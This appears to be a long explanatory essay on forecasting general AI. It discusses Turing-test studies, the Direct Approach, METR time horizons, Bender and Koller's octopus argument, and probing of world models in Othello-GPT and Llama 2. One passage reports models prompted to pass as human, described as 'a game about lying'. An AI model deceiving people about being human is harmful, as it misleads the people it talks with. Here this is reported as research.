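In 2025 Jones and Bergen ran the three-player game, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and has to pick the person. The judges were students and paid online volunteers, who again had five minutes. GPT-4.5, told to play a particular kind of young person, won 73% of its games, and Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56% with the same instructions. Without those instructions, GPT-4o won 21% and ELIZA won 23%. "It's relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans," Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

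By Epoch's definition, though, a score of 73% does not make GPT-4.5 indistinguishable from a person, because judges who could not tell the two apart would pick the machine half the time. The judges noticed a consistent difference between GPT-4.5 and the real people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Llama's 56%, which was not significantly different from chance, is closer to what the Direct Approach means by indistinguishable. Jones also describes the test as "a game about lying" for the models, which can score high by acting the way judges think a person acts.

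Other experiments vary the format. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell a real group discussion from one generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3, and participants were right 61% of the time. The researchers expected longer discussions to be easier to judge, as the Direct Approach implies, but found no significant effect of length. This is weak evidence against the Direct Approach, because the discussions were short and a small effect could have gone unnoticed. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73% of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%, so an expert judge would not yet gain much from such a model's help.

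All these tests are much shorter than the forecast needs. A five-minute chat is a few hundred words at most, while the low end of Epoch's range for transformative AI is over 3,000 tokens. The chat doesn't show whether the machine can keep an argument consistent over fifty pages, notice days later that a result was wrong, or learn from being corrected.

*RogueAI* (2026) observes that language models now routinely pass as human in casual settings, and that few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. The premise had been that fluent, fitting text was rare enough to be a sign of thought. Much the same happened with the Winograd schemas, and this should worry anyone who relies on indistinguishability over short texts. It is less of a problem at the lengths Barnett and Besiroglu have in mind, where shortcuts should be harder to sustain, but nobody has run a test of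 that length.

### Objections, and what Barnett says to them

The Direct Approach compares what the model writes with what people write. A common objection is that a low loss has no clear connection to human ability, since people are worse than GPT models at predicting the next token. The objection is mistaken because, as Barnett answers, the method doesn't compare the model with a person who predicts text.

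A better objection is that *E* is specific to one family of models and one collection of text. It is the loss those models would approach with unlimited training, which need not equal the entropy of human language. Barnett accepts this but thinks the two should match if the family of models is broad enough. He concedes that they may not match in practice, for example because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

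The concession matters because even a small error in *E* would have a large effect. If the true entropy is lower than *E* by just 0.01 nats, no amount of computation would get such models below *d* = 0.01, and an ideal judge would always detect them within about 176 tokens on average. The fitted value of 1.69 is given to two decimal places and, as Liu notes, has no error bars. He converts it to about 0.54 bits per character, while other methods of estimating the entropy of English cluster around 0.8. Most of those estimates are upper limits, so they don't refute the lower figure, but they show that nobody knows the entropy nearly as precisely as the forecast requires.

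The calculation also assumes that language is stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that one long sample has the same statistics as any other. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that this isn't literally true. Sempere wonders whether it fails for texts that announce new discoveries. Critics similarly object that an important paper isn't a typical sample of earlier papers, because it goes beyond them. Barnett replies that models already write new things, such as poems, and that he wants to know how hard it is to train a model that thinks reliably over long stretches. His aim is reasonable, but writing a new poem in a familiar style is very different from finding a new law of physics.

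Another objection is that a scientific task could take far longer than the length of the resulting paper suggests. Scientists build instruments and run experiments because reading alone won't tell them whether an idea is right, and a short equation may be the product of years of thought. Barnett largely agrees. He says the model predicts when machines will reason reliably over long texts, and that he finds it questionable to assume economic transformation will follow.

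Another problem has grown since 2023, because developers now train models further after text prediction, which makes them better at tasks but makes their writing less like ordinary human text. A model can therefore become more capable while its writing becomes easier to tell from a person's. This doesn't undermine the upper bound, since Barnett and Besiroglu never claimed that developers would have to imitate people. But loss on human text no longer tracks what these models can do. Training the agents that now write software took many orders of magnitude fewer than 10³⁵ operations.

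### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure that avoids most of these problems because it doesn't involve imitation. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the time a task takes a person. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a one-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour.

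Measuring the time horizon also needs no theory of understanding, and no judge to guess what is human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It lists horizons of three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

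If the horizon is now 16 hours, a working month of about 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away. Reaching it would take ten months at the recent rate and two years at the older one.

METR (May 2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the trend is hard to measure at the lengths more relevant to forecasts of general AI. A 50% success rate is also far below what an employer would accept, and the tasks are tidier than most jobs. In a separate METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, but the result suggests that good scores on set tasks may not carry over to real projects.

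### What a trend cannot show

Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the main forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, point out that all extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. (Language models drafted most of their text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They rate growth in computing power as a highly robust signal, the continuation of scaling laws as a medium one, and specific dates as the least robust. They also say that the link between loss and general intelligence is unclear, and that researchers have not systematically reproduced or stress-tested the influential models.

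Their review even raises the possibility that the field is "pre-paradigmatic", a term the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used for fields whose members don't share standards for what counts as evidence. If so, more data may not settle the argument, because people who disagree about what intelligence is will interpret the same curve differently. The review suggests looking at whether models trained at a cost of $10 billion or more can handle genuinely unfamiliar problems, but says that nobody yet knows how to tell real generalisation from very good interpolation.

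One foreseeable barrier is a shortage of text. At 10³⁵ operations, the DeepMind formula implies training on about 10¹⁸ tokens, thousands of times more text than the public web is thought to hold. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the good public text between 2026 and 2032. Synthetic text might make up the difference, but the scaling law doesn't cover it because DeepMind fitted the law to human text.

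Other proposed barriers come from theories of what machines lack, such as Yann LeCun's view that they need to learn from the physical world. METR's trend could count against such a theory if its defenders named a task, or a length of task, that no system could manage without what the theory says machines lack. If they predict only that machines will eventually stop improving, the trend is compatible with their view however long it continues.

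## The octopus argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) They made this claim testable by giving examples of requests that they said such a system would fail to handle. The paper appeared shortly before language models became famous, and it drew on two older arguments, by John Searle and Stevan Harnad.

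### The Chinese Room and the all-Chinese dictionary

Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, published the Chinese Room argument in 1980. He was arguing against some researchers' claim that programs like Roger Schank's literally understood stories. These programs used scripts to answer questions about the stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. A program with a restaurant script can answer that he didn't eat the hamburger.

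Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese characters, and a rule book in English tells him which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger, or even that it is a story. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

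The best-known reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system (man, rule book and paper) understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese words mean. Defenders of the reply say this shows only that the man doesn't understand, since his head might now contain a second set of abilities he can't access. Both sides rely on intuitions about a rule book far too large for anyone to memorise. The argument also makes no prediction that a forecaster could check, because Searle assumes from the start that the answers are perfect.

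In 1990, the cognitive scientist Harnad asked how symbols get their meaning, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose you want to learn Chinese and have only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every word you look up leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad thought learning this way was hard but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts by using what they know of other languages and the world. He thought it was impossible for someone with no first language. His solution was to connect a basic set of words to the senses and build the rest from those. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description, and recognise a zebra the first time she sees one.

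One reply is that a large enough network of symbols may fit the world in only one way. If you remove the station names from a metro map, people who know the city can often still recognize it from how the lines cross. Xie and Alanwar cite a similar argument by Anders Søgaard that reference is probably learnable from raw text, because the patterns in which words occur together are stable across languages and across other kinds of data. But people can recognize the map only if they already know the city, so the reply is better evidence that a learner needs very little contact with the world than that it can learn without any.

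### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Let *E* be the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative intents, which are the things people use expressions to do, such as inform, ask or socialise. Meaning is then a set of pairs (*e*, *i*):

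*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Understanding an expression *e* means working out the intent *i* behind it. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window in the room. An intent can also concern something abstract, like a bank account, but it always concerns something outside language.

A second relation, *C*, pairs each expression with its standing meaning, which stays the same whoever uses the expression. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) links this to a distinction in the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice between what an expression means and what a speaker means by it. Listeners use the standing meaning and what they know about the situation to work out the speaker's intent. If someone says that a photographer asked her to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to realise that she means a pose with one hand inside her coat. Bender and Koller claim that a model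 cannot learn either relation from text alone, because text contains only the expressions and not the intents or standing meanings paired with them.

Bender and Koller illustrate the claim with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. O has never seen anything that A and B talk about. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

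Small talk goes well, because it is mostly social and only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. O has no idea what ropes and coconuts are, and replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say she has supplied the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O can't help, and the bear eats A before she notices that she isn't talking to B. If she had noticed, O would have failed the Turing test.

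Two further thought experiments don't require the creative thinking that the bear example does. In one, a model learns from all the Java programs on GitHub, without seeing any program's output, and must then run a program. In the other, a model learns from English text and a large set of uncaptioned photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a new picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are "ridiculous" and say that this is their point. Someone who knows what Java or English means can do these tasks, but the training data don't include what the model would need to do them.

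They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. This is good evidence that children need other people to learn a language, but weaker evidence about machines, which don't have to learn the same way.

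The argument is narrower than people often assume. Bender and Koller say that it doesn't apply to systems that also learn from captioned photographs, records of whether a conversation succeeded, or reading tests with marked answers. Most current chatbots have had some training of this kind, so the argument as Bender and Koller stated it doesn't cover them, though most of what they learned still came from text.

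### A principle and a prediction

Bender and Koller argue that, in principle, nobody can learn a relation between text and something else from the text alone. They also predict that a system that hasn't learned meaning will sooner or later make mistakes that reveal this. Searle would have accepted something like the principle, but his argument rules out the prediction, because the man in his Chinese room never makes a mistake.

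"Climbing towards NLU" connects the two by remarking that people constantly form new intents about a changing world, so that O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This overlooks the possibility that O learns rules for answering messages it has never seen. Children learn a procedure for addition that works on new sums instead of memorising every sum, and a system that predicts text might find procedures too.

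Bender and Koller tried their examples on GPT-2 in December 2019. Given a prompt in which someone with a few sticks was running from a bear, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a more elaborate prompt in which a survivalist gives advice. In one continuation, he recommends punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. In another, he says to hold the sticks overhead, which is close to the usual advice to look as large as possible, but he adds, "Your heart will stop and you will not feel fear."

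Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". Four of its five continuations began with a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the fifth had none. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system that learns only by predicting text.

That prediction turned out to be wrong almost immediately. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, learned by predicting text and could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) also cites work in which much smaller models learned to add. OpenAI trained GPT-3 the same way as GPT-2, but with about a hundred times as many parameters and much more text. Bender and Koller had said that the amount of text was irrelevant to their point. It clearly mattered to their prediction, even if it may be irrelevant to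 the principle.

Current chatbots usually give sensible advice about the bear, and can suggest improvements to a catapult. This is weaker evidence than the sums, because these systems have had the extra training that Bender and Koller exempt from their argument, and the octopus paper has been on the web for six years. The web is also full of advice about bears, whereas O overheard only two people chatting. But B probably hadn't fought a bear either, and most of what people know about bear attacks comes from reading or hearing about them. B does, however, know from experience what a stick feels like and how hard a person can swing it.

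Bender and Koller discuss one case that would count against them. In 2018 researchers built a translation system from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated pairs. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as those that learn from human translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they immediately suggest replying that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Bar-Hillel held the opposite view. When machines passed Levesque's test, it met the same response. If defenders of the principle always respond this way, no performance can count against it.

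### Replies about meaning

A conceptual role theorist can deny that meaning requires a link between expressions and communicative intents. For Piantadosi and Hill, O's "coconut" could get its meaning from its connections to O's other internal states, such as those for "palm", "shell" and "throw". Bender and Koller reject such a definition because it leaves out what they see as a core function of language, conveying intents to other people. The two sides could agree on everything O can do and still disagree about whether O has learned any meanings.

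Mandelkern and Linzen challenge a different step. O's "coconut" goes back to people who have handled coconuts, much as Luke's "Peano" goes back to Peano, so perhaps O refers to coconuts as well. But Kripke thought a speaker has to intend to use a name as the person he got it from did. If I hear "Napoleon" and give the name to my pet aardvark, I am not talking about the emperor. O may not know that the signals are a language, so it isn't obvious that it has any such intention. Even if O does refer to coconuts, that won't help it answer the message about the catapult.

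The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that language models can meet the conditions for referential grounding without a body. They rely on theories on which an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and the system has the state because it carries that information. If people rate a model's answers about bears and prefer the true ones, training strengthens states that track facts about bears, and tracking those facts is then the states' function. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that this kind of feedback can ground a model's states, and that text prediction alone may do so in limited domains. One objection is that raters reward what looks true to them. But people also learn much of what they know from teachers who are sometimes wrong, and we still take the learners' words to be about things.

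Guerzhoy compares O to an astronomer. Early astronomers watched lights move across the sky without knowing what they were, and eventually found the right theory, partly by preferring simple explanations. O could likewise consider all the possible worlds above the sea and settle on the simplest one that explains the messages. Guerzhoy suggests that O might start with words about tides, which O can observe, though he recognises that this is a kind of cheating. He then asks whether physical and mathematical constants such as π could play the same role. An octopus that knew some geometry might recognise the digits of π in the messages without seeing what A and B see.

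This makes it plausible that O could learn something about the world above, but it doesn't show how much, and a simple theory can be wrong. The astronomers also had an advantage over O, because they could see the lights whose movement they were trying to explain.

In a 2023 essay, Bender answered those who think that enough text can teach meaning. She asks readers who know no Thai to imagine themselves in the National Library of Thailand, after someone has removed every book that contains pictures or non-Thai text. She thinks they would never learn what the Thai words mean, however long they stayed, and that anything they did work out would depend on knowledge they brought with them. This is persuasive as an account of a human visitor. But suppose that after a very long stay the visitor could answer new exam questions in Thai as well as a good student. Bender could still say that the visitor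 doesn't understand Thai. Many people would want to know what the visitor was missing, and "the relation to communicative intent" would be an answer only for those who already accept her definition.

Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is too early to say whether text alone can teach meaning. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, concluded that scepticism about future models "may be premature" because they knew of no definitive reason why such models could not come to understand language. Xie and Alanwar report a similar view from the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who wants researchers to find out what the models represent before deciding whether they lack grounding. Researchers have begun to investigate this in models trained on Othello moves and on directions through a city.

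### What a learner can recover from assertions

Programmers often write tests into their code. For example, the line "assert x == 3" stops a program unless x equals 3. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to hold, so a learner who sees this line after "x = 3" gets a clue about what "=" does. Bender and Koller accept that one might learn the meaning of Java this way. They add that a developer would have to build in the ability to recognise tests, and they count this as partial grounding.

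In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a learner could acquire from assertions under ideal conditions. Their learner may ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a true answer. It must then give each expression an internal label. The learner succeeds if, for every context, the labels of any two expressions are enough to tell whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

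The learner can always work out which expressions are equal if every expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. It lists all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. Given "2+2", it asks whether this equals the first string, then the second, and so on until it gets a "yes" at "4", whose position in the list becomes the label for "2+2". Given "3+1", it also stops at "4", so both expressions get the same label. The learner has found that they are equal without being told what a number is.

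Now suppose that the same expression in a language can have different values. A function called leq() checks whether a number *n*, written in the program, is smaller than *M*, a fixed number whose value the programs never reveal. The learner has to find out when leq() has the same value as True. Suppose it asks about every *n* up to 1,000 and the answer is always "yes". *M* might be infinite, in which case the two are always equal, or it might be 1,001, in which case they differ when *n* is 1,001. No finite number of questions is enough, because a value of *M* just above the largest *n* it has asked about would also fit all the answers. Merrill and colleagues give an English version, in which a text states that *n* is less than some number, without specifying the number.

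The proof works only if the learner must be right in every one of infinitely many cases. Merrill and colleagues point out that if *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs about *M* by repeatedly halving the range. For a limit of one million, this takes about 20 questions. The difficulty also doesn't seem to come from a lack of grounding, since a person with eyes and hands who didn't know *M* would be just as stuck after the same tests. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder than code.

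### Entailment from the probabilities of sentences

A second theorem is more favourable to the idea that meaning can be learned from text. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about why people write what they do, someone who knew exactly how likely people were to write each text could work out which sentences entail which others.

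In the simplest version, speakers pick at random from the sentences they believe to be true. Let *p*(*xy*) be the probability that a text begins with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*. Then *x* entails *y* if and only if

*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*)

In other words, a speaker who has just said *x* is as likely to say *y* next as to repeat *x*. Suppose that John has no cats, one cat or two cats, with equal probability, and that a speaker can choose from only three sentences: "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". If he has two cats, the last two sentences are both true, and the speaker picks each half the time. Otherwise, only one sentence is true.

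A text begins "John has two cats. John has a cat." with probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. It begins "John has two cats. John has two cats." with the same probability, and because the two are equal, having two cats entails having a cat. The probability of "John has a cat. John has two cats." is also 1/12, but the probability of "John has a cat. John has a cat." is 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, because a speaker who knows of only one cat can say nothing else. Since these probabilities differ, having a cat doesn't entail having two.

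Nobody talks like this. In the more realistic version, speakers try to be informative and brief, as Grice thought people do. The probability of a text is proportional to exp(α × information − cost), where α is a positive constant that sets how much being informative matters. A sentence that follows from what the speaker has already said carries no new information. Saying *y* after a sentence that entails it is therefore exactly as pointless as saying *y* twice, which gives the test

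*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*, end) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*, end)

Here "end" means the text stops after that sentence. The proof assumes listeners take in everything the first time, so speakers gain nothing by repeating themselves. It also assumes the probabilities are exactly right. Estimating them by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences to test four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ to test ten-word sentences. The first figure is roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3. A language model can estimate the probability of texts it has never seen, but people so rarely say the same sentence twice in a row that getting *p*(*yy*) wrong barely increases the model's training loss.

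Merrill and colleagues tried the method on an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible states of the world, using texts from simulated Gricean speakers. With a very simple language model trained on these texts, the test distinguished entailed pairs from other pairs better than chance. The researchers also proved that an ideal model encodes every relation of meaning if every difference in meaning changes the probability of some text. But the proof doesn't provide a way to extract those relations, and there may be none that a computer could carry out.

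*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) then ran the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 2, with standard sets of sentence pairs. The test detected entailment well above chance, and worked better with models that predicted text better. But on most of the data, the scores differed in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. According to the theory, "I have two cats. I have a cat." should be an unlikely text because the second sentence is redundant. The models generally gave entailed sentences higher scores than the theory predicts, relative to sentences that didn't follow.

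The explanation may be that people repeat themselves much more than Grice's ideal speakers do. Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences in books, news, reviews and other text followed from the five sentences before them. They estimated that ideal speakers would produce such sentences only about once in a hundred thousand. For example, writers' explanations often restate the claims they support. Overlapping words might also account for part of the result. Bender and Koller cite McCoy and colleagues (2019), who found that BERT's entailment predictions depended partly on how many words two sentences shared.

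So text carries information about how the meanings of sentences are related, and models pick up some of it, though not in the way the 2022 proof assumed. This counts against the claim that text contains no trace of meaning, but Bender and Koller don't quite claim that, since they allow that models learn a "reflection" of meaning. They can also point out that entailment relates sentences to other sentences. If you swapped "cat" and "dog" everywhere in the world's text, the pattern of entailments would be the same apart from the swapped labels, and a learner who knew only that pattern couldn't tell which word named which animal. Whether such a learner would be missing something essential depends on whether meaning is an inferential role or a connection to the world.

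### What language researchers thought in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reported the survey mentioned earlier, in which researchers split almost evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. Julian Michael, who led it, had also written *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on Bender and Koller's argument. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues since 2019. The published percentages are for those 327, about 5% of the researchers with that many papers.

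| Statement, shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computation, understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% |
| Some model that also has images, sensor data and the like could do so | 67% |
| Text-only tests can, in principle, measure how well a model understands | 36% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards general AI | 57% |
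| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% |

The survey did not define "understand" or "general AI" and asked people to use the definitions they thought the field should use. Only 3% to 5% called any of the questions about understanding ill-posed.

Respondents split evenly on text-only models overall, but the results differed widely between groups. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and 58% of men agreed, compared with 37% of women. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Reweighting the answers to match the membership lowers agreement to roughly 45%. Many respondents also heard about the survey on Twitter, where much of the argument about the octopus took place.

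The 16-point rise when the model has images and sensors suggests that a fair number of researchers accepted something like Bender and Koller's principle and thought other data could fix the problem. The answers also show that people don't always connect understanding with general AI. Since 57% saw significant steps towards general AI and 49% denied that a text-only model could ever understand, at least a few per cent must have held both views. These views are consistent if general AI comes from systems that learn from more than text, or if it doesn't require understanding.

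### What a forecaster can take from the octopus

Bender and Koller wrote that language models might well become important components of a system that understands language as people do. They wanted researchers to ask whether the field's work was leading toward that kind of understanding, and they weren't forecasting general AI. But others have used the octopus argument as a reason to expect slow progress, so it matters what would follow if the argument were sound.

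If the principle alone is sound, it implies very little about when general AI will arrive. A thermometer has no communicative intents, but its readings are useful because people know how to interpret them. Similarly, a program that O wrote might run correctly even if O meant nothing by it, and A could build a better catapult from O's suggestions. Most definitions of general AI concern what a system can do. Only a definition that requires understanding in Bender and Koller's sense could rule out text-only systems permanently, and it might rule out one that was already doing most people's jobs.

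A forecaster who uses the argument to predict a delay in general AI therefore needs its prediction about how text-only systems will perform, as well as its claim about meaning. The prediction's best-defined example, arithmetic, was proved wrong within months. The general version, that a system's use of language will "eventually diverge" from that of someone with real intents, includes no deadline or error rate. It could still be right about rare and unfamiliar situations, which matter a great deal if a machine is to run unsupervised. To make it useful for forecasting, its defenders would have to describe a kind of situation in advance and say how badly a text-only system will do in it.

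Even then the delay might be short. The argument implies that developers should add images, interaction and feedback, which they have been doing for years. Bender and Koller don't estimate how much of this a system needs, and current systems may already have enough. General AI could be a long way off if a machine needs something like a childhood among people, but supporting that claim requires a theory of learning, which they don't offer.

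Their point about A as a listener is of more immediate use to forecasters. People are so good at finding sense in what they read that A accepts "Cool idea, great job!" as a comment on her catapult. For the same reason, a forecaster who relies on conversations with a model, or on judges' impressions of it, will tend to overrate it. A better test would be to have someone build the catapult from the model's instructions and measure how far it throws a coconut.

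## Othello and street maps: whether models represent the world behind the text

The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment finds patterns in messages without forming a picture of the islands. Many people think language models work the same way, and some forecasts that general AI is far off depend on this view. Davis's forecast is one example, because he and Marcus thought deep learning could not build a model of a described scene. If they were right, more training on text would only produce better statistics about words, and general AI would require a different method.

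To check whether a network that predicts text keeps track of a situation, researchers can look inside it for a world model, an internal representation, usable for prediction, of how things are and how they change. This is easiest when the world is small and completely known, such as a board game.

### A network that saw only lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly give each disc's current colour.

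Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a string of up to 60 tokens, such as "C4" and "H6", which name the squares where players put their discs. The network started with a random vector for each token, so it initially had no information that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board at all. Its only training task was to predict the next move.

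In games the network had not seen, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not simply memorised games. When Li and colleagues trained a copy only on games that did not open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

A network might predict legal moves by using many rules of thumb, without tracking the board. To test whether Othello-GPT tracked the board, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small, separate program trained to extract information from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes its input. Li and colleagues recorded Othello-GPT's activations after each move in many games. They trained a probe to predict from those numbers whether each square was empty, black or white, and tested it on positions not used in training.

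A powerful probe might itself compute the board from some record of the moves. Li and colleagues therefore ran the same kind of probe on the untrained network, whose activations also carry traces of the moves. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of squares for the trained network and 26.2% for the untrained one.

The trained network's activations encode the state of the board, but the network might not use that information. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, though the hand doesn't use that information. Li and colleagues tested whether the network does. They took a position, chose a square, and adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different colour there, without changing the list of moves. Changing a disc's colour changes which moves are legal, so if the network uses its board, it should now predict different moves.

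After the edit, the network's predictions matched the edited board more closely. Scored against that board, they contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is stronger because the network could not have learned what to do on those boards from any game it had seen.

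### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20% on Othello-GPT. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the network codes squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than as black or white. A linear probe classified about 99.6% of squares correctly using "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% using black, white and empty.

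The network's code of "mine" and "yours" makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. To convert it to colours, a probe has to classify a disc as black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and weighted sums can't express that kind of either-or condition. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical accuracy with the new code, and success even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

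A simpler probe is less likely to have computed the board itself. The linear encoding also allows a much simpler intervention. Nanda and colleagues found the direction in the activations that represents "mine" on a given square. Adding a vector in that direction cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in a game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions at this stage, so it seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

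Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board, and that these features were very similar across models. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies offered. The findings show that the result isn't limited to one small network, though all seven models were still learning a game with simple, fixed rules.

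### Places and dates in ordinary text

Every token in an Othello game is about the board, but ordinary text mentions locations only in passing. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world in Llama 2, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it the names of 39,585 places, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from those activations.

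They scored the probe with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With the largest Llama 2 model, the probe scored 0.91 on places left out of its training. A similar probe for the death years of historical figures scored 0.84. The score for places within New York City, many of them obscure, was only 0.36. Smaller models did worse on all three.

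Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might store only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn where the countries are and put every place in the middle of its country, so the map would be in the probe, not the model. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and had them locate places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct spot than it put the place itself. Leaving the country out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing would give 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents the geography, and concede that regional labels could still explain the result.

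They have less evidence that the model uses this information. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they found a single neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed the neuron's activity at different values, the model's predictions of which decade some famous works came from changed.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same collections, with 17,381 American places and 29,503 works, and the smallest model. It looks beyond straight directions for curves and surfaces in the activations that follow time and place, and it finds them. But such a map is static, and Gurnee and Tegmark describe it as an ingredient of a world model rather than a model of what causes what.

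### A robot's position in program code

Bender and Koller imagined a system that learns from Java programs without seeing what any of them does. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, ran a related experiment with Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. They trained a network on 500,000 examples, each consisting of five pairs of grids, showing the grid before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself. The network never saw the grids in between. When given new pairs, the trained network wrote a program that turned each "before" into its "after" 92.4% of the time.

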